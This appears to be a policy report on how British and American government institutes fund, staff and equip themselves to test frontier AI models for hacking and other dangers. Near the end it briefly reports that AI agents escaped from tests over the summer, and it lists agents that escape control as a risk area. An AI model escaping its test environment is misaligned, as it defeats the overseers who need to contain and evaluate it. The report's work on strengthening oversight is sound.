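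Estimates of the budget gap between the British and American institutes differ because they count CAISI's money differently. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* counts the $10 million that Congress provided and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund and puts the figure at about a sixth. Congress gave CAISI the same amount three years in a row, while frontier models went from struggling with beginners' hacking exercises to breaking into hardened networks.

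The British government is still adding to AISI's funding. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that AISI received £240 million in 2025, which must cover several years if its annual budget is £66 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes another £120 million but doesn't say what period it covers. At £66 million a year, it would pay for nearly two more years.

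American proposals for CAISI's budget range widely. The think tank IFP estimated in 2026 that $26 million a year would pay for basic tests and $84 million for all the office's tasks under the president's AI Action Plan. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, before Mythos Preview came out. A House bill would provide $20 million, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country, so comparing budgets as a share of government spending isn't much use. By that measure, IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain.

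The June executive order gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury new testing work but no new money. The whole order is subject to the funds Congress had already provided. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objects that the order doesn't explain how the agencies will staff the tests, and that CISA, which had to help design them, had lost a third of its workforce.

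### Recruitment, pay and clearance

People who understand both machine learning and hacking are the hardest to find. A machine learning researcher can get a model to perform well but may not know whether its attack would work on a real company's network. An experienced hacker would know, but might conclude that a model is weak when the actual problem is badly set up software around it. AI companies want the same people. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that expert testers could easily earn more in industry.

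Britain uses a "technical allowance" to make its pay more competitive. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the ordinary salary of £74,605. IFP bases its American estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the general federal scale in Washington in 2025, and expects senior researchers to need more. NIST could use its special hiring powers to pay them more.

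Neither government can win recruits on pay alone, so AISI also advertises early responsibility, the chance to publish and access to unreleased models. Canada's experience suggests that people may stay once they've joined. CSE lost only 2.8% of its staff in the year to March 2026, excluding retirements and fixed-term contracts. CAISI has been much less stable, which may matter as much as salary to specialists who could work anywhere. Chris Fall, who took over after the White House removed Collin Burns, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press reports that other staff have left too, and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

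Security clearance takes months after someone accepts a job. LawAI's *US Tech Force* puts the usual American wait at two to six months or more, and foreign business ties can lengthen it. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months, so a tester who waited six months could miss two generations of a model. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* reports that about 250 people CISA wanted to hire were waiting for clearance in September. It also reports a White House announcement that the agency has added more than 200 people to important jobs and expects to add more than 400 others.

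Interim clearances let recruits start work while investigators finish their checks. LawAI thinks agencies use them too unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that a recruit will fail the final check. AISI sponsors its recruits' clearance and says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, but they should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. This could make it harder for AISI to hire a British researcher who has spent those years at a laboratory in San Francisco, even though it needs people with that experience.

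### Borrowed staff and outside contractors

The main American hiring scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. The June order required OPM to expand the scheme's route for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days.

Tech Force has grown slowly. In May it had hired about 200 people, but only ten had started work. By November about 500 had started, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. An Energy Department official blamed the delay on how long agencies take to bring in recruits. The scheme also has to make up for large staff losses. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported from OPM data that the government had lost more than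 16,500 people in IT jobs since Trump took office.

Few of the recruits are likely to test frontier models. The OPM notice for the cybersecurity role describes the work as protecting federal systems, and LawAI found that the scheme's list of projects didn't include model evaluation. LawAI would add it, partly because work that people can't do outside government might attract better candidates.

The scheme also borrows managers from technology companies, and its partners include OpenAI, xAI and Google's public-sector business. The companies nominate employees, who take unpaid leave. Federal rules forbid these employees to take outside pay or make decisions that would unduly benefit them financially, but the scheme expects them to be able to keep deferred pay, such as shares they will receive over several years. If a manager on leave from OpenAI helped review a rival's model, a delay to that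 model could make the manager richer. Ethics officials have to judge such conflicts case by case. The White House was much stricter with Burns, who had given up his Anthropic shares.

Britain also uses secondments, and AISI's advert includes them. A seconded tester keeps a job elsewhere to return to, so the same conflict could arise if that job is at an AI company. The government is paying for an NCSC centre in Manchester to train its own cyber and AI experts. Training them avoids the conflict but will take years to produce experienced testers.

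IFP suggests that CAISI borrow staff from other American agencies or sell tests to them, but regards both as stopgaps. It also supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could fund parts of NIST, including CAISI. That money would be more flexible than a government grant. But some of it could come from companies that CAISI tests, so it would be safer to spend it on training than on tests. IFP would leave the core work to public funding.

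Contractors can provide skills that an agency needs only occasionally. AISI brought in SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy. In October, the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry knowledge it had developed with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale is also a Tech Force partner. A contractor that helps write a government test learns what the government is looking for, and that knowledge would be valuable to any developer that later hired the contractor. Agencies can reduce this risk by adding their own secret questions after the contractor has finished.

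### Computing power and help from developers

Computing is a smaller problem than staffing. In its $84 million plan, IFP budgets roughly $6 million for computing, or $8 for every $100 it spends on staff and overheads. That $6 million would pay for more than 30,000 runs at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy.

Secure computing is harder to provide. AISI can run open-weight models on Britain's public supercomputers, but a closed model normally stays on its developer's machines. To compare its answers with secret information, testers need a copy inside a classified building or an approved connection to one. The NSA and Cyber Command have formed a joint task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, most of the technical expertise will come from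 the NSA's AI centre. The staff best able to assess new models may therefore have less time to do so because they will spend much of it on installation.

Testers need the developers' help as well as their permission. The developer supplies the version without safeguards and knows which settings bring out a model's best performance. In June Anthropic promised to provide American agencies with engineers and computing power for their tests. This would save time, but a tester who can't set up the model alone has to trust that the company's engineers have done it properly. CAISI could check its own setup of DeepSeek V4 Pro because it had the weights and a published score to reproduce, but it may have neither for an unreleased closed model.

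Governments can also depend on AI developers financially. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for their models. Ministers may hesitate to confront two companies that provide so much of the laboratory's computing, even though it won't assess their models for the government. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, quoted by the Associated Press, sees a wider danger in letting AI companies police themselves without defining the role of government testers. The companies also support outside evaluation firms, but can limit those firms' access or stop using them.

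### How many teams would it take?

A rough calculation shows how much work a full programme of reviews would involve. Suppose that six developers each release four major models a year, and that every model gets a 30-day review. That makes 24 reviews. The average number under way at any time is

24 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2

so two teams seem to be enough. The next rows make the example more realistic. All the inputs are assumptions.

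| Part of the work | Assumption | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| First reviews | 24 reviews of 30 days | 720 days of review a year; 2.0 reviews under way |
| Retests | Half the models need ten more days after the developer changes them | 840 days of review a year; 2.3 reviews under way |
| Risk areas | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and agents that escape control each need their own team | 6.9 teams |
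| People | Five people in each team | About 35 people |

Even if the 24 releases fell at random, three or more reviews would be under way about 32% of the time and four or more about 14% of the time, not counting retests. In practice, developers often release models close together because they watch one another. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. If each model had needed a 30-day review before release, all five reviews would have overlapped in the last week of August. Covering three risk areas for each model would have taken 15 teams, or 75 people.

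AISI's technical staff could just about cover such a peak if most of them dropped their research, but CAISI's couldn't. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so CAISI's $10 million would pay for at most 28 of them, fewer than the example needs in an average week, with nothing left for computers. An agency that tested only for hacking, as the June order requires, would need about 12 people on average and 25 at the late-August peak, and the NSA can presumably find that many.

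The example leaves out people who build new tests, study open-weight models or are on holiday. Four releases a year may also be too low an estimate, since Anthropic alone released Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between April and September. But a team might handle two reviews at once if most of the work is automated, and OpenAI's three September models might have shared some tests. Even if CAISI needed only half as many teams, it would still have too few in a month like September.

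### Can the agencies keep pace?

The Associated Press concluded in November that the American government's ability to check AI systems independently hadn't kept pace with them. How quickly models complete the tests supports this conclusion. IFP expected a set of tests to last many years without major updates, freeing the engineers who built it for other work. AISI's ranges haven't lasted nearly that long. Mythos Preview completed both earlier ranges, and the Astra models beat the newer range, Zero Energy, in the first results AISI published from it. An institute that tests models' hacking ability therefore needs staff to build new ranges continually.

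Some tests take longer for models to beat. The security company Irregular uses real software and hardware, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the challenges in its hardest group. But on the next hardest group, success rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, so models may soon solve the remaining challenges too. A range that every model beats can still be useful as a warning. Engadget quotes AISI's view that the Astra models can probably do more than AISI's tests showed, and the NCSC told companies to repair their systems faster without needing to know exactly how much more.

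Reports also arrive late. AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra 89 days after OpenAI released the model, by which time OpenAI had already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI was much faster with the newer model, publishing 18 days after its tests ended. Public dates probably make the agencies look slower than they are, because developers and ministers can hear results privately before anyone writes a report. But hospitals and banks don't get these private briefings, so the public dates are the right ones for them.

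Even when computing is cheap, interpreting the results takes a lot of staff time. At the median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy used about $2,000 of tokens, roughly what a specialist costs for a day and a half at IFP's rates. But somebody then had to work out what the model had done from records of 12 attacks, most of which lasted many hours. IFP points out that testers must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Sayash Kapoor, who studies tests of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that passes a test by booking the correct flight, although it made a serious mistake on the way. Similarly, readers can't tell from a score of 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy that a faulty router made the attack easier.

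Other AI models, preferably from a different family, can do some of this reading and could pick out the strange parts of the records. People would still have to check any findings that might delay a release or lead to a warning to every hospital in the country. An agency that doubles its spending on computing without hiring anyone will mostly get a longer queue of records for the same people to read.

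The best reply to the pessimists is that governments don't need to measure everything. Developers already test general ability well, and IFP assigns few people to it even in its larger plan. An agency could concentrate on a few dangers, such as a model taking over a defended network or helping someone make a pathogen. For each danger, it would need to know only whether the model's ability passes a set threshold, which is easier than measuring that ability exactly. The June order takes this approach by limiting testing to hacking.

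This argument is persuasive for planned reviews. It makes AISI's task look manageable, and even CAISI might cope if Congress provides the money that IFP recommends. ENISA still has to show that it can test quickly, and outsiders can't judge the NSA. But a short list of dangers goes out of date. The agents that escaped from tests in the summer and the cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December both involved problems that an ordinary hacking test could miss. An agency with a short list therefore also needs some experienced staff with no assigned test, who can look for abilities that aren't on the list. Managers would call on them first when five reviews overlapped, so the agency would need to protect their time.
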